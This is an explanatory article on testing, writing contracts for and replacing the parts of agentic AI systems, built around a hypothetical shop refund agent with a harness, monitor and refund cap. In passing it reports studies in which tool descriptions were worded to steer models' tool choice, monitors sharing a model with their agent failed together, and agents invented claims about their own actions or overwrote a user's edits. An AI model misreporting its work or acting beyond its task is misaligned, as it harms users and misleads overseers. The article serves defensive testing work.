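# Testing, replacing and certifying the components of agentic AI systems

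## What agentic systems are made of, and what testable and replaceable mean

An agentic AI system is software in which a model repeatedly chooses an action, receives the result and chooses again until the task ends. The model is normally a large language model, a neural network trained on large amounts of text to respond to text with text. The model can only produce text on its own, and it becomes part of an agent when ordinary code connects its output to tools, such as a database query or a payment service, and returns the results to the model. Programmers already use agents to write and review code, and *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) gives the example of a bank that uses one to automate its loan approvals.

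An agentic system contains both specified and learned components. A specified component, such as a payment function, has a written description of what it must do that is precise enough for a tester to judge whether an output is right. A learned component, such as a language model, gets its behaviour from training, and no document specifies what it should produce for every input. Software engineers have well-established, effective methods for testing specified components one at a time and for replacing one with another. It is much less clear how useful those methods are for learned components.

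### One turn of the loop

A hypothetical online shop runs a refund agent. Its main model is a language model that decides the next action. The agent has one tool that looks up orders and another that pays refunds. A retriever finds the relevant paragraphs of the shop's refund policy, and a monitor, also a trained model, checks proposed refunds for policy violations. A few lines of ordinary code block any refund above 200 dollars. All figures about this shop are illustrative.

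A customer writes that the kettle from order 5512 arrived cracked and that she wants her money back. The harness, the ordinary code around the main model, first builds the context, which is all the text the model will receive. It joins the shop's instructions, a description of each tool, the conversation so far and a few paragraphs of policy. The policy paragraphs come from the retriever, which is built around an embedding model, a trained network that turns each passage into a list of numbers so that passages with similar meanings tend to get similar lists. Ordinary code then picks the paragraphs whose lists are closest to the list for the customer's message.

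The main model takes this context and produces a short structured text that names the look-up tool and the order number 5512. The tool has not run yet. The harness parses the text and checks that a tool of that name exists and that the order number is well formed. If either check fails, a well-built harness sends an error message back to the model and runs nothing. If both pass, the tool runs and returns the record, which shows one kettle, priced at 64 dollars, paid for by card and delivered nine days ago. The harness adds the record to the context, and the turn ends.

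On the next turn the model proposes to refund 64 dollars. Because this action moves money, it has to pass more checks. The cap compares the amount with the 200-dollar limit, so it would have stopped a 640-dollar refund however persuasive the surrounding text was. The monitor uses the conversation and the proposed refund to estimate whether the refund breaks the policy. The payment tool runs only after these checks. On a third turn the model writes to the customer, and the loop ends.

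Huo and colleagues call the record of such a run a trajectory. Each step contains the model's reasoning, its proposed action, the action the system actually took and the resulting observation. A trajectory of three turns is short, and agents that fix reported problems in software projects often need more than 40 steps. A mistake in the first step, such as a misread instruction, can go unnoticed until the agent ends up in an infinite loop.

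The refund agent follows ReAct, a pattern that alternates reasoning and tool calls. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (Nowaczyk, 2025) contrasts ReAct with ReWOO, in which the model first drafts a complete plan, with placeholders for the tool results, and the system then runs the tools. Planning first helps testers because code or a person can check the whole plan before any money moves.

### The usual parts

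Nowaczyk describes an agent that looks after the power systems of autonomous service vehicles, and divides it into finer parts than those in the refund example. When an overheating alert arrives, a goal manager turns it into a diagnosis task. A planner drafts a hypothesis (fast charging in hot weather has unbalanced the battery cells) and a sequence of steps. A verifier checks the hypothesis against known failure modes, and a tool router prepares the calls. An execution gateway validates the parameters and runs a simulation. If the predicted risk exceeds a limit, a safety supervisor authorises a reversible cut in the vehicle's power and raises a ticket. If any check fails, the supervisor leaves the vehicle alone and passes the case to a human.

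Smaller systems merge several of these parts. In the refund agent the main model does the planner's work and the harness does the gateway's.

| Part | Its work | In the refund agent | Specified or learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness | Builds the context, parses output, runs tools, keeps state | The shop's own code | Specified |
| Main model | Chooses the next action | A language model from an outside provider | Learned |
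| Planner | Breaks a task into steps | The main model | Usually learned |
| Tool router | Turns an intended action into a call to a particular tool | The main model names the tool; the harness finds the function | Mixed |
| Tools | Fetch information or act | Order look-up and payment | Usually specified |
| Memory | Keeps information between turns or between cases | Conversation log and case notes | Specified store, often with model-written content |
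| Retriever | Finds relevant text | Policy retriever | Mixed: learned embedding model, specified search |
| Verifier | Checks a proposal before it takes effect | The 200-dollar cap | Either |
| Monitor | Allows, flags or blocks inputs, outputs or actions | The policy-violation monitor | Either; here learned |

The last column is a rule of thumb, and its mixed entries call for some caution. A case-notes database can work perfectly and still return a false note that the main model wrote last week. Verifiers are also a difficult case, because Nowaczyk wants them to be deterministic, meaning that the same input always gives the same verdict, but also recommends combining rule-based checks with criticism from a language model. The rules can easily meet his standard, but a language model acting as critic will usually have difficulty meeting it.

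### Tests, mocks and oracles

A unit test is an automatic check of one component in isolation. For the refund cap, a unit test submits a refund of 200.00 dollars, which should be approved, and then one of 200.01, which should be refused. An integration test checks that two or more real components work together. For example, the tester gives the harness a proposed refund as text, lets it call the real payment tool on a test account, and looks for one payment of the right amount. An end-to-end test, as Huo and colleagues describe it, runs the complete flow from the user's input through every layer to the final outcome.

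Testing a component in isolation usually requires a mock, which stands in for another, real component during the test. A mock payment tool can return "paid" without moving money, or return a timeout whenever the tester wants one. One of several variants is the stub, which ISO/IEC's *Systems and software engineering* (2026), a draft standard on measuring software quality, describes as a skeletal or special-purpose version of a module, used to develop or test another module that depends on it.

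Every test also needs an oracle, which is whatever decides whether the observed result is correct. For the cap, the oracle is a comparison of two numbers, but no such comparison exists for the agent's reply to an angry customer. Huo and colleagues describe correctness in agents as often "distributional rather than point-valued", meaning that the same query may get different but acceptable replies on different runs. An oracle for such replies has to accept legitimate variation and still catch real faults. A person can do this, but slowly. A second language model is faster, but it is also a learned component and needs testing itself.

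### Testability

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC define testability and replaceability in ISO/IEC 25010, their quality model for software products. The current edition is ISO/IEC's *Systems and software engineering* (2023), and the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Systems and Software Engineering* (2024) reprints its text unchanged. The standard defines testability as a product's capability to let people design and perform "an objective and feasible test" of whether it meets a requirement. Testability is part of maintainability, which is how easily maintainers can modify a product. The definition presupposes a requirement, so it can't be applied where nobody can state one.

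The usual answer to what makes a test feasible goes back to Binder (1994), whose *Design for Testability in Object-Oriented Systems* names two conditions, controllability and observability. In a passage that Schrammel quotes in an invited talk, Binder writes that a component's tester must be able to "control its input (and internal state) and observe its output". Testers need to control the input to be sure what caused an output, and they need to see the output to be sure how the component processed the input. Both conditions are matters of degree. *Controllability and Observability*, a TU Delft course page on software testing, describes them as how easily a tester can supply inputs and invoke the wanted behaviour, and how easily the tester can see whether the system behaved as expected.

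These conditions matter because a test can easily miss a defect. UBC's course notes, *Testability*, explain that a test has to execute the relevant code in a way that triggers the defect, and the wrong result has to reach a point where the test can compare it with the expected one. The notes add two practical properties to Binder's pair: how well a tester can isolate the part and automate the test.

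The payment tool does well on all of this. Its input is an order number, an amount and a request identifier, all of which a tester can set. The internal state that matters is the payment provider's record of the order, which the tester can set to unpaid, paid or already refunded using a test account. The output is a status code and a ledger entry, and the tester can see both. Suppose the written requirement is that the tool refunds only paid orders, never returns more than the customer paid, and pays once for each request identifier however often the request arrives. To check the last condition, the tester sends the same request twice and counts the ledger entries. The tool passes if there is one and fails if there are two.

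The main model meets Binder's conditions better than one might expect. The harness builds the context, so a tester can specify every character of the input. The model normally keeps nothing between calls, so there is no hidden state to set up before a test. Its output is text, which anyone can store and inspect.

Language models are hard to test partly because of the internal state that Binder mentioned in brackets. That state consists of an enormous set of learned numbers, which someone testing an outside provider's model usually cannot set or read, and the random draws that select each next piece of text. The same context can therefore lead to an order look-up on one run and an immediate refund on the next. Huo and colleagues compare the effect to flaky tests in conventional software, which pass and fail without any change to the program. *Testability of Software Components* (Roy Freedman,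 1991) adapted controllability and observability from hardware testing. Freedman held that a testable program shows no inconsistencies between input and output, an older and stricter standard that a language model fails as people normally run it.

Fixing the random draws, where the provider allows it, would remove some of the inconsistency, but it would not establish a requirement to test against. The shop's policy may permit any of three responses to the cracked kettle: refunding it at once, asking for a photograph or offering a replacement. Some requirements on the model are precise enough to test objectively, such as never proposing a refund before looking up the order, but they cover a small part of what the shop wants from it.

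A passed test certifies less about a learned component than about ordinary code, mainly because it tells the tester less about the next case. Two tests, at 200.00 and 200.01 dollars, are nearly enough to verify the cap, because the cap is a single comparison that the tester can read. A model that handles the cracked kettle complaint properly may mishandle the same complaint in angry capitals, and the tester can't read a line of code to predict one result from the other.

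Existing measures of testability do not capture the difference. The ISO/IEC draft includes a ratio called testable dependency, which is the share of tests depending on other products that can run on a stub instead. If 40 of the shop's tests depend on the payment provider and 36 of them can use a stub, the ratio is 36/40, or 0.9. The shop could score a perfect 1.0 for its main model by substituting a stored reply in every test. That score would be accurate, but it would provide evidence only about the harness, not about the model.

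### Replaceability

In the quality model, replaceability is the capability of a product to take the place of another specified product "for the same purpose in the same environment". It is part of flexibility, the characteristic that replaced portability in the 2023 edition. According to the notes to the definition in the Bureau of Indian Standards text, upgrading to a new version is an important case, and replaceability reduces the risk of lock-in to one supplier.

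This definition of replaceability concerns whole products, while an agent's builder mostly wants to exchange parts. arc42, a community site on software architecture, uses "interchangeability" only for exchanging a component inside a product whose surroundings and behaviour stay the same. Electropedia's official entry *interchangeability* (2013) applies the word more broadly, to any product, process or service that can replace another "to fulfil the same requirements". The choice of term matters little, because the ISO/IEC draft on measurement allows that a component can sometimes count as a product in its own right, and on that reading the definition of replaceability also applies to an agent's parts.

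Suppose the shop changes its payment provider. The new service has different field names and a different login, so a programmer writes an adapter, a thin layer of code that translates between the two. The shop then reruns its existing tests. Surprises are still possible, because the old service may have behaved in ways that nobody wrote down, such as always answering within a second. But the tool's purpose is written down, so the shop can check whether the new service fulfills it.

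An adapter for the main model is just as easy to write, but it does much less to make the model replaceable. As arc42 points out, an adapter can hide a provider's interface but not the model's capability and behaviour. Builders develop prompts, tool-calling conventions and output formats around one particular model. A second model can accept the same inputs, return well-formed outputs and still behave differently, so the builder has to run evaluations to establish that the two are equivalent.

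It is not obvious how to combine such evaluations. The ISO/IEC draft has a ratio for this too, called product quality equivalence, which is the share of relevant quality measures on which the new product equals or beats the old one. The ratio gives every measure the same weight. If a new main model matches or beats its predecessor on nine of the shop's ten measures, it scores 0.9, even if the tenth, on which it does worse, is the rate of refunds to people who should not get them. Computing the ratio also requires knowing whether the new product is equal or better on each measure, but for a learned component each measure is an estimate from a limited number of runs.

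Replacing one learned part can also disturb another. The quality model defines modularity as the capability to limit the effect that changes in one component have on the others. If the shop installs a better retriever, no interface changes, and the harness still receives a few paragraphs of policy and puts them in the context. But the paragraphs are different, and the main model may respond to them with different actions.

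### Reliability as a matter of architecture

Nowaczyk makes the boldest case for the importance of parts and boundaries. In December 2025 he claimed that reliability is "first and foremost, an architectural property". In his account, it depends on how engineers divide a system, how they specify and enforce the interfaces between the parts (through contracts, which state what each part needs and what it must provide), and what supervision they build around the parts that reason, remember and act. He accepts that models matter too, but argues that without the right structure even the best will behave inconsistently and resist auditing. He summarises this view as "models propose, architectures dispose", and supports it with design principles, the vehicle example and results that other researchers have reported for particular patterns.

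How plausible this is depends on what reliability means, and Nowaczyk uses the word in two ways. He formally defines it as consistently achieving intended outcomes, within acceptable bounds of safety, security and cost, and with evidence that failures are known and contained. When he discusses the vehicles, he describes it as "not the absence of failure, but the boundedness of failure modes". The claim looks right for boundedness, almost by construction, because the cap limits every refund to 200 dollars whichever model is used.

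Achieving the intended outcome consistently is harder. Suppose the main model proposes a 150-dollar refund for a blender that, on a fair reading of the customer's own messages, he dropped down the stairs. The proposal passes every specified check: it is well formed, the order exists, the customer paid 150 dollars, and the amount is under the cap. To avoid losing the money, the shop depends on the retriever to find the right paragraph, the main model to apply it, and the monitor to flag the refund if the model does not. All three rely on training. The architecture determines where they sit in the system and what they can access, but not how often they are right.

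So the claim needs to be tested on running systems, and it is specific enough to test. If architecture matters most, changing the checks around a fixed model should affect the failure rate more than changing the model and keeping the checks fixed.

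## Choosing component boundaries and writing contracts for them

Before the shop can vary the checks around a fixed model, it has to decide where the model ends and the checks begin, and write a contract stating what each must provide to the other. Without that contract, nobody can tell which part is at fault when a refund goes wrong.

### Where one component should end

The classic advice on boundaries comes from David Parnas's 1972 paper *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*. Parnas took a small program that produces an alphabetical index of lines of text and divided it into modules in two ways. In the first design, each module carried out a processing step, such as reading the lines or sorting them. In the second, each module contained a design decision that might later change, such as how the program stores lines in memory, and the rest of the program could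 use that module only through a few functions. Both designs would work, but a new storage format would mean changing almost every module in the first and only one in the second. Parnas called the principle behind the better design information hiding.

For the refund agent, the decisions most likely to change are the payment provider, the 200-dollar limit, the wording of the policy and the main model. If a programmer copies the provider's field names into the model's instructions, the shop will have to change the prompt and retest the model when it next changes provider. The provider's details stay inside the payment tool if the tool accepts only an order number and an amount.

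This principle is hard to apply to a language model. A programmer who hides a storage format knows what it is and can keep other modules from relying on it. Nobody has a list of the patterns in a model's output, so other components can come to rely on one by accident. The shop's parser might work only because the current model always writes amounts with two decimals.

The most useful boundary in an agent is between proposing an action and executing it. In Nowaczyk's design, a planner may propose a call to a tool that does not exist, but the router will reject it. The separation also lets the shop start cautiously by running a new agent with mock or read-only tools and checking what it would have done.

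Limiting what each tool can do matters just as much. A tool that accepted any database command would save the shop some programming, but every promise about what the agent cannot do would then depend on the model. A refund tool that can only return money to the card that paid for the order cannot send money to a stranger, whatever the model writes. The shop can also have the harness supply some arguments instead of the model. If the harness reads the customer's identity from the login session, a customer gains nothing by claiming to be someone else.

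Component boundaries deserve care because many reported bugs occur there. In *Where Agent Frameworks Fall Short*, Zhu, Mu and colleagues (2026) classified 5,669 bug reports from five popular toolkits for building agents. They attributed about a quarter to programming interfaces, and found more bugs caused by interfaces, configuration and parsing than in older deep-learning software. The main symptom in 76% of the reports was incorrect functionality.

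### A contract for the payment tool

Contracts usually follow Bertrand Meyer's "design by contract". A precondition must hold before a call, and the component must ensure that the postcondition holds afterwards. A contract for the payment tool might look like this.

| Clause | Content |
|---|---|
| Types | Order number: four digits. Amount: a whole number of cents, above zero. Customer: identity from the login session. Request identifier: a unique string from the harness |
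| Preconditions | The order exists, belongs to this customer and has a completed payment. This refund plus earlier refunds does not exceed that payment |
| Postconditions | Exactly one new ledger entry carries this identifier and amount. The money goes to the original card. No other order changes |
| Error results | `unknown_order`, `wrong_customer`, `not_paid`, `exceeds_payment`: no money moved. `outcome_unknown`: the provider did not answer, and money may have moved |
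| Repetition | Same identifier, same arguments: the tool returns the first result and pays nothing more. Same identifier, different arguments: `identifier_conflict`, and no money moves |

In Meyer's scheme, the caller is responsible for meeting the preconditions, and the component need not check them. Relying on the caller is unwise when a language model chooses the arguments, so the payment tool should check every precondition itself and return an error if one fails. It should also check the total and write the ledger entry in a single step. Otherwise, two simultaneous refunds could both pass the check and together exceed the amount left on the order.

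The repetition clause makes the tool idempotent, meaning that repeating a call has the same effect as making it once. Suppose the provider refunds 64 dollars for the kettle, but its reply gets lost. The call times out, so the harness repeats it with the same identifier. The harness receives the original result, and the customer gets only one refund.

This only works if the harness creates the identifier and reuses it. If the harness passed `outcome_unknown` to the main model, the model might propose the refund again, and the new proposal would get a new identifier. The limit on total refunds would stop a second refund of 64 dollars but not a second partial refund of 20 dollars. So the harness should settle the unknown outcome before the model gets another turn.

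The 200-dollar cap and the monitor are not part of this contract. The shop may change the cap every month, and the contract should not change with it. A tester can turn each clause of the contract into a test, and a mock of the tool must satisfy the same clauses.

### A contract for the main model

Writing a contract for the main model is much harder. The shop can guarantee some clauses, can state others only as rates, and cannot put the rest into a form a tester could check.

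| Clause | Grade | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Every action that runs names an existing tool and has well-formed arguments | Guarantee | Validation or constrained decoding |
| No refund runs before a look-up of the same order | Guarantee | The harness's record of look-ups |
| On the shop's usual messages, the model proposes an outcome the policy permits at least 97 times in 100 (illustrative) | Rate | Repeated trials of one model version |
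| No message, however cunning, persuades the model to propose a wrong refund | Not checkable | Nothing |
| The model treats every customer fairly | Not checkable as written | Nothing, until the shop defines "fairly" |

The two ways to guarantee a format are validation and constrained decoding. With validation, the harness parses the finished output and refuses to run anything malformed. Constrained decoding acts earlier, while the model is writing. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time by giving every possible next token a probability and drawing one. Constrained decoding removes the tokens that would break the required format before each draw. The output can still be cut off at a length limit. And if the format requires, for example, an order number and has no way to mark it as missing, the model has to enter some number even when it doesn't have one.

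The guarantee about look-ups is also a guarantee about which actions run. The model can still propose a refund too early, but the harness blocks it. Generally, the harness enforces most of the guaranteed clauses in the model's contract.

A rate is weaker, and it means little unless the shop specifies which messages the 97% refers to, who or what judges the proposals, and which model version and settings it tested. If customers start writing about different problems, the old figure no longer applies.

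Some clauses cannot even be stated as a rate. A rate requires a distribution of inputs, and fraud has no fixed distribution because a fraudster chooses each message after seeing how the agent responded to earlier ones. The shop can measure how often a fixed set of known attacks succeeds, but that supports a different and much weaker promise. Fairness cannot be stated as a rate because there is no oracle, meaning a reliable way to judge whether a given answer is fair. The shop could usefully test whether the same complaint gets the same answer in two dialects, but that covers only part of what people mean by fairness.

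### Recent proposals for agent contracts

Several researchers have tried to write contracts for whole agents. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) proposes one that allows for different good outcomes. The contract lists the required context, the kinds of request it covers, a class of acceptable outcomes, a procedure for grading a run, and operating limits. Any outcome in the class satisfies the contract, including a justified refusal to decide. For the cracked kettle, the class would contain the three responses that the shop's policy permits. This is a sensible way to write the requirement, but grading a run still requires difficult judgments, such as whether it was reasonable to ask for a photograph when the customer had already sent one.

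The most ambitious proposal, *Agent Behavioral Contracts* (Bhardwaj, 2026), defines compliance numerically. It separates hard constraints, which an agent must never break, from soft ones, which it may break briefly. An agent satisfies the contract at level (p, δ, k) if it meets two conditions, each with probability at least p over a session: it breaks no hard constraint, and whenever the share of satisfied soft constraints falls below 1 − δ, it recovers within k steps. For example, with p = 0.95, δ = 0.1 and k = 3, an agent that falls below 90% of its soft constraints must recover within three steps, and each condition must hold in at least 95% of sessions.

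This definition is useful because it allows for randomness without excusing every failure. The evidence for the framework is less convincing. Bhardwaj ran 1,980 sessions with seven models and reports that agents with contracts detected 5.2 to 6.8 soft violations per session that agents without contracts missed. But an agent without a contract presumably has nothing that looks for violations, so the difference mostly reflects whether a detector was running. Agents complied with hard constraints 88 to 100% of the time, so compliance has to be described as a rate even for hard constraints.

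Bhardwaj also proves a theorem about drift, a score between 0 and 1 for how far behaviour has moved from its specification. If drift follows a particular random process, its long-run average is α/γ, the natural drift rate divided by the recovery rate. The proof does not show that agents follow that process. The recommended design rule, that γ should exceed α, only keeps the average below 1, the maximum score.

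The three letters are also not always defined the same way. *AgentAssay* (2026), a proposal for testing agents by repeated trials, presents its passing verdict as a certificate of (p, δ, k)-satisfaction, where k is a number of consecutive observations and δ is a ceiling on drift. An agent can therefore pass without a check on whether it recovers from a soft violation in k steps. Buyers of an agent with such a certificate should ask which definition it uses.

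Other proposals restrict what can run instead of predicting what the model will do. In *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026), a tool call needs a proof that it keeps to the contract. The main theorem covers any sequence of requests, so it holds whether the model is good or bad. It depends instead on four assumptions, including that each operation changes the state only in permitted ways. The shop would therefore have to trust the payment tool's contract, which testers at least know how to examine.

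*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) describes a method for checking the sequence of tool calls during a session against logical formulas. Its formal definition of a valid agent covers every sequence the agent could produce, but a session shows only one of them. A session that passes the check is therefore only weak evidence that the agent is valid.

Even resource limits are hard to guarantee fully. *Agent Contracts* (2026) sets budgets for resources and time, but acknowledges that stopping a model during a call would need support from its provider. Without that support, the harness can only refuse to start the next call, so a call already in progress can exceed the budget.

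### Coupling across clean interfaces

A contract helps most when a change behind the interface affects nothing else. Engineers knew well before language-model agents that learned components do not work this way. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, a 2015 paper by Sculley and colleagues at Google, summed up the problem as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". A trained model mixes all its inputs together, so changing one input can change the importance of the others.

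A tool's description is part of its interface with the main model, even though a programmer would treat it as documentation. The model chooses tools based on their names, plain-language descriptions and parameter lists, and never has access to their code.

Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, gave models a request and two tools that did the same thing. They added a sentence to one description calling the tool the most effective for the purpose and recommending its use whenever possible. GPT-4.1 used that tool correctly in 78% of cases and the other in 11%. The order of the tools also mattered. With identical descriptions, GPT-4.1 used the first tool correctly in 80% of cases and the second in 14%. *BiasBusters* (2025) found that scrambling or swapping descriptions also changed which of several equivalent tools models chose.

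These models are older, but newer ones show the same effect. *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* (Li, Qiao and Gao, 2026) tested five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, changing one field at a time. When an email tool's parameter was renamed from `to` to `recipient_id`, the models chose that tool over an otherwise identical one in only 1 to 10% of trials. When the parameter was renamed to `receiver` instead, they chose the tool in 35 to 51% of trials, close to an even split.

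This was partly reasonable, since an email address is not obviously a "recipient ID". When a request required sending a copy to a second person and only one tool could do that, all five models picked the right tool. So wording seems to matter most when the request leaves a choice between tools, as refund requests often do. If the shop has one tool for refunds and another for store credit, a rewritten description could lead the agent to give customers one instead of the other while both tools still pass all their tests. Li and colleagues turned off or minimised the models' extended reasoning where they could, so the size of the effect may differ in an agent that uses it.

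Poor descriptions are common too. *From Docs to Descriptions* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,831 servers that offer tools through the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools. It found incorrect parameter meanings in 3,449 servers and missing descriptions of return values in 3,093. The shop should keep versions of its descriptions, as it does with code, and retest the model's choices when a description changes.

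Two learned parts can also be coupled without an interface between them, because they share the same weaknesses. Contracts for chains of agents usually assume that the parts fail independently, so that a builder can multiply their reliabilities to get the reliability of the chain. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) tested this assumption, which the original framework had relied on. They ran 18,000 missions in which one agent handed work to another, and scored the results with fixed rules. When both agents ran the same model, both failed on 90% of the missions where at least one failed. Using a different model for the second agent reduced this overlap, but choosing one from another vendor brought no significant further reduction.

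The effect of shared failures depends on how the parts are combined. If every part must succeed, shared failures help, and multiplying the parts' success rates underestimates how often the system succeeds. Shared failures do harm when a second part is supposed to succeed where the first fails. Suppose two agents each fail on 39% of missions, roughly the rate in the experiment. If their failures were independent, both would fail on about 15%. With a 90% overlap, both fail on about 37%, so the second agent adds almost nothing. The main same-model test used a fairly small model, Mistral Small 24B, and stronger models may share fewer failures. Even so, when a monitor runs on the same model as its agent, multiplying their failure rates does not reliably estimate how often both fail.

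Assuming nothing about how failures are related is safe, but the resulting guarantee is often too low to be useful. For four parts that each work 75% of the time and must all succeed, the guaranteed minimum for the whole is zero, because each part could fail on a different quarter of the tasks. Bhardwaj and colleagues get a higher minimum by measuring how often parts succeed together. In one four-stage system, data on pairs supported a minimum of 25%, and data on groups of three raised it to 41%. They limit any such certificate to the tested mix of tasks, arrangement of parts and model versions, so it does not carry over to an upgraded model.

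### Bugs that neither side explains alone

*Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent-reactive bug as one that appears only when the model produces a particular kind of output and the harness handles it badly. The researchers collected 32,373 issues from the public trackers of two coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini-CLI, and two toolkits for building agents, LangChain and CrewAI. They removed issues that were not bugs, could not involve a model call or had attracted little discussion, then read the remaining 3,037. They judged 255, or 8.4%, to be agent-reactive.

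The largest group was 108 silent errors, where the agent seems to work normally but the result is wrong. Another 71 bugs were crashes. The rest were error messages in place of an answer (34), loops of repeated attempts (33) and hangs (9).

One silent error began when a conversation in which Codex was editing a Java project grew long. The harness replaced the conversation with a short summary that left out the edits already made. The model then drew up a new plan as if it had just started and waited for the user, which was reasonable given its context. The summary was well formed, so checking its format would not have caught the error. A contract for the summariser would have needed to require that summaries preserve completed work, which is much harder to check.

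In a simpler case, LangChain crashed after a user switched to a different model, flan-t5-xl. The parser expected labelled lines for the model's thought, action and action input, but flan-t5-xl replied with a polite offer of help. The parser found no action and raised an exception. This issue drew 81 comments and 124 thumbs-up reactions, the most in the sample.

Breaches of instructions led to silent errors much more often than breaches of format. Silent errors followed in 54 of 67 cases where a model ignored its instructions, and in 18 of 20 where it invented a claim about what it had done or seen. Unexpected tool arguments led to silent errors in only 9 of 62 cases. So the failures that validation can catch also tend to be the ones somebody would notice anyway.

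The harness still strongly affects what a failure looks like. Unexpected arguments mostly crashed LangChain, often made Gemini-CLI retry repeatedly, and mostly produced raw error messages in CrewAI. This somewhat supports Nowaczyk's emphasis on architecture, but the four projects also ran different models and tasks, so it is weaker evidence than a test that changes the harness and keeps the model fixed.

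Users and developers often had different ideas about where to make repairs. In 168 of the 255 cases, users complained about the harness or submitted a change to it. Developers merged a harness change in 62 cases and explicitly blamed the model in 39. In one of those 39 cases, Codex had overwritten a user's own edits. The user suggested checking the file's version before applying the model's changes, in effect a precondition. An OpenAI developer replied that the team had tried this and that the problem "needs to be addressed at the model level". Developers openly contradicted users like this in only 19 cases. In 116 cases they took part without committing to where the fix belonged, and in 38 they did not respond.

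Issue reports are a skewed sample of failures. Someone has to notice a bug before reporting it, so the 108 silent errors are probably undercounted relative to crashes. The researchers also required issues to have more discussion in some projects than in others, which makes comparisons between projects unreliable. The two annotators developed their categories together on a small sample, then divided the remaining 95% of the issues, so most issues got their initial label from only one of them. The sample excludes closed-source agents such as Claude Code. The researchers didn't count successful runs, so the 8.4% is a share of discussed bug reports and doesn't measure how often agents fail.

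## Unit testing the ordinary code with a mocked model

Because the harness enforces most of the guaranteed clauses in the main model's contract, a tester can check those clauses without calling the model. The tester writes the model's replies by hand, including malformed ones a real model might produce once in ten thousand conversations. This makes some bugs at the boundary between model and harness easy to reproduce. For example, a test can reproduce the LangChain crash with a mock that replies with a polite offer of help.

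### Running the harness without a model

The tester first needs a way to swap the model, which is hard if the harness opens its own connection to the provider deep in the code. If the harness instead receives the model as an argument (dependency injection), the shop can easily pass in the real model in live use and a mock with the same interface during tests.

Some frameworks have a built-in way to swap the model. Pydantic AI, an open-source Python toolkit for building agents, has an `override` function that replaces an agent's model during a test. According to Pydantic's *Unit testing*, this works even when the tester can't access the code that starts the agent. Pydantic also recommends a global setting that blocks requests to real models, so that forgetting an override can't lead to unnoticed charges.

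Next, the tester writes the mock's replies in the order they should arrive and starts the harness with a customer's message. The harness then runs its usual loop. The payment tool also needs a mock or a test account.

The test then compares the results with what was expected. It can check the calls (which tools ran, how often and with what arguments), the state left behind (such as the ledger and the conversation log), and the trace (a record of every step, including refused ones). The final message to the customer is the least useful thing to check, because the tester wrote it.

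### Fixed replies, scripted functions and recordings

Pydantic AI comes with two mocks. The simpler one, TestModel, calls all of the agent's tools and then returns some text or a structured result. It is a short program that generates arguments to fit each tool's schema, the machine-readable list of the tool's parameters and their types. Pydantic's *Testing and Evals*, an early version of the guide, explains that TestModel contains no machine learning. A test with TestModel takes a few lines to write and will quickly expose a tool that crashes whenever it runs.

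In the guide's own example, a weather agent has a tool that takes a place and a date, and consults one service for past dates and another for future ones. The test prompt is about London on 28 November 2024. TestModel calls the tool with the place "a" and the date 1 January 2024 regardless of the prompt, because those values fit the schema. The test passes, but the code for future dates never runs. In the refund agent, any positive number of cents fits the schema, so nothing in the schema would make TestModel propose a refund above the cap.

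The other mock, FunctionModel, calls a function that the tester writes. The function receives the messages so far and a list of the agent's tools, and returns the next reply. In the weather example, it finds the date in the user's question and passes it to the tool, so a question about 1 January 2032 runs the code for future dates. The function can also check what the harness sent. The function in the guide stops the test if the second request does not contain the tool's result. For the refund agent, a similar function could check that the policy paragraphs reached the context.

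A tester can also save a provider's real replies and play them back. *An Empirical Study of Testing Practices in Open Source AI Agent Frameworks* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2025) includes a test that intercepts a web request to OpenAI's embedding service, returns a response saved in a file, and checks that the code extracts a non-empty list of numbers.

A recording has the provider's exact format, including details a tester might not think to script. But recordings go stale, because the test still passes on the old format after the provider changes it, and the recording still contains the reply to the old prompt after the shop rewrites it. Longer recordings are also fragile, since a changed harness may make a request that was never recorded. Huo and colleagues note that current testing frameworks give little support for replaying an agent's run.

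Scripted functions are therefore the best default for testing rules such as the cap. Recordings are most useful for checking that the harness can read the provider's actual output, and for preserving failures from live use.

### Three scripts for the refund cap

Suppose order 7031 is for a coffee machine that cost 300 dollars. The test uses the shop's real harness, parser and cap, but replaces the payment tool with a mock that follows the tool's contract and records every call.

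The test must ensure that only the cap can stop a refund, so the monitor is a mock that approves everything. Each script also begins by looking up order 7031, because the harness blocks any refund that comes before a look-up. Without that step, the test would pass even if somebody had deleted the cap.

In the first script, the mocked model looks up the order, proposes a refund of 25,000 cents (250 dollars), and then writes to the customer. The test checks that the payment tool received no call, that the trace records the cap as the reason for the refusal, and that the model's next context includes the refusal. A companion script proposes exactly 20,000 cents and expects one payment. It is needed because a harness that refused every refund would pass the first script. The companion script would also catch a cap implemented with cents and dollars mixed up, which would refuse anything above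 two dollars.

In the second script, the model proposes a refund for order 7031 but leaves out the amount. The harness should return an error that names the missing field, and should not call the payment tool. A badly written harness might treat the missing amount as zero when it checks the cap, then forward the original request without an amount. The payment tool ought to reject that request, but a test of the harness should not depend on it. The model then proposes a corrected refund of 250 dollars, which the harness must refuse because it exceeds the cap. The script tests this second attempt because retries sometimes run through separate code, where a programmer may have forgotten to include the check.

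In the third script, a single reply contains two refund calls of 150 dollars each. Each amount is below the cap and together they don't exceed what the customer paid, so every check passes and the shop refunds 300 dollars. The code meets the requirement as written, because the cap applies to single refunds. The shop has to decide whether it meant to cap the total for an order.

If the limit applies to the total, the test should expect one payment of 150 dollars and one refusal, each matched to the call it answers. A harness that runs both calls in parallel may still fail, because each call can read a total of zero before the other has added its payment. The mock payment tool should take a fraction of a second to respond so that the calls overlap. Another version of the script, with 50 dollars in the first call and 250 in the second, catches a harness that checks only the first call in a reply.

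### Traces and partly scripted conversations

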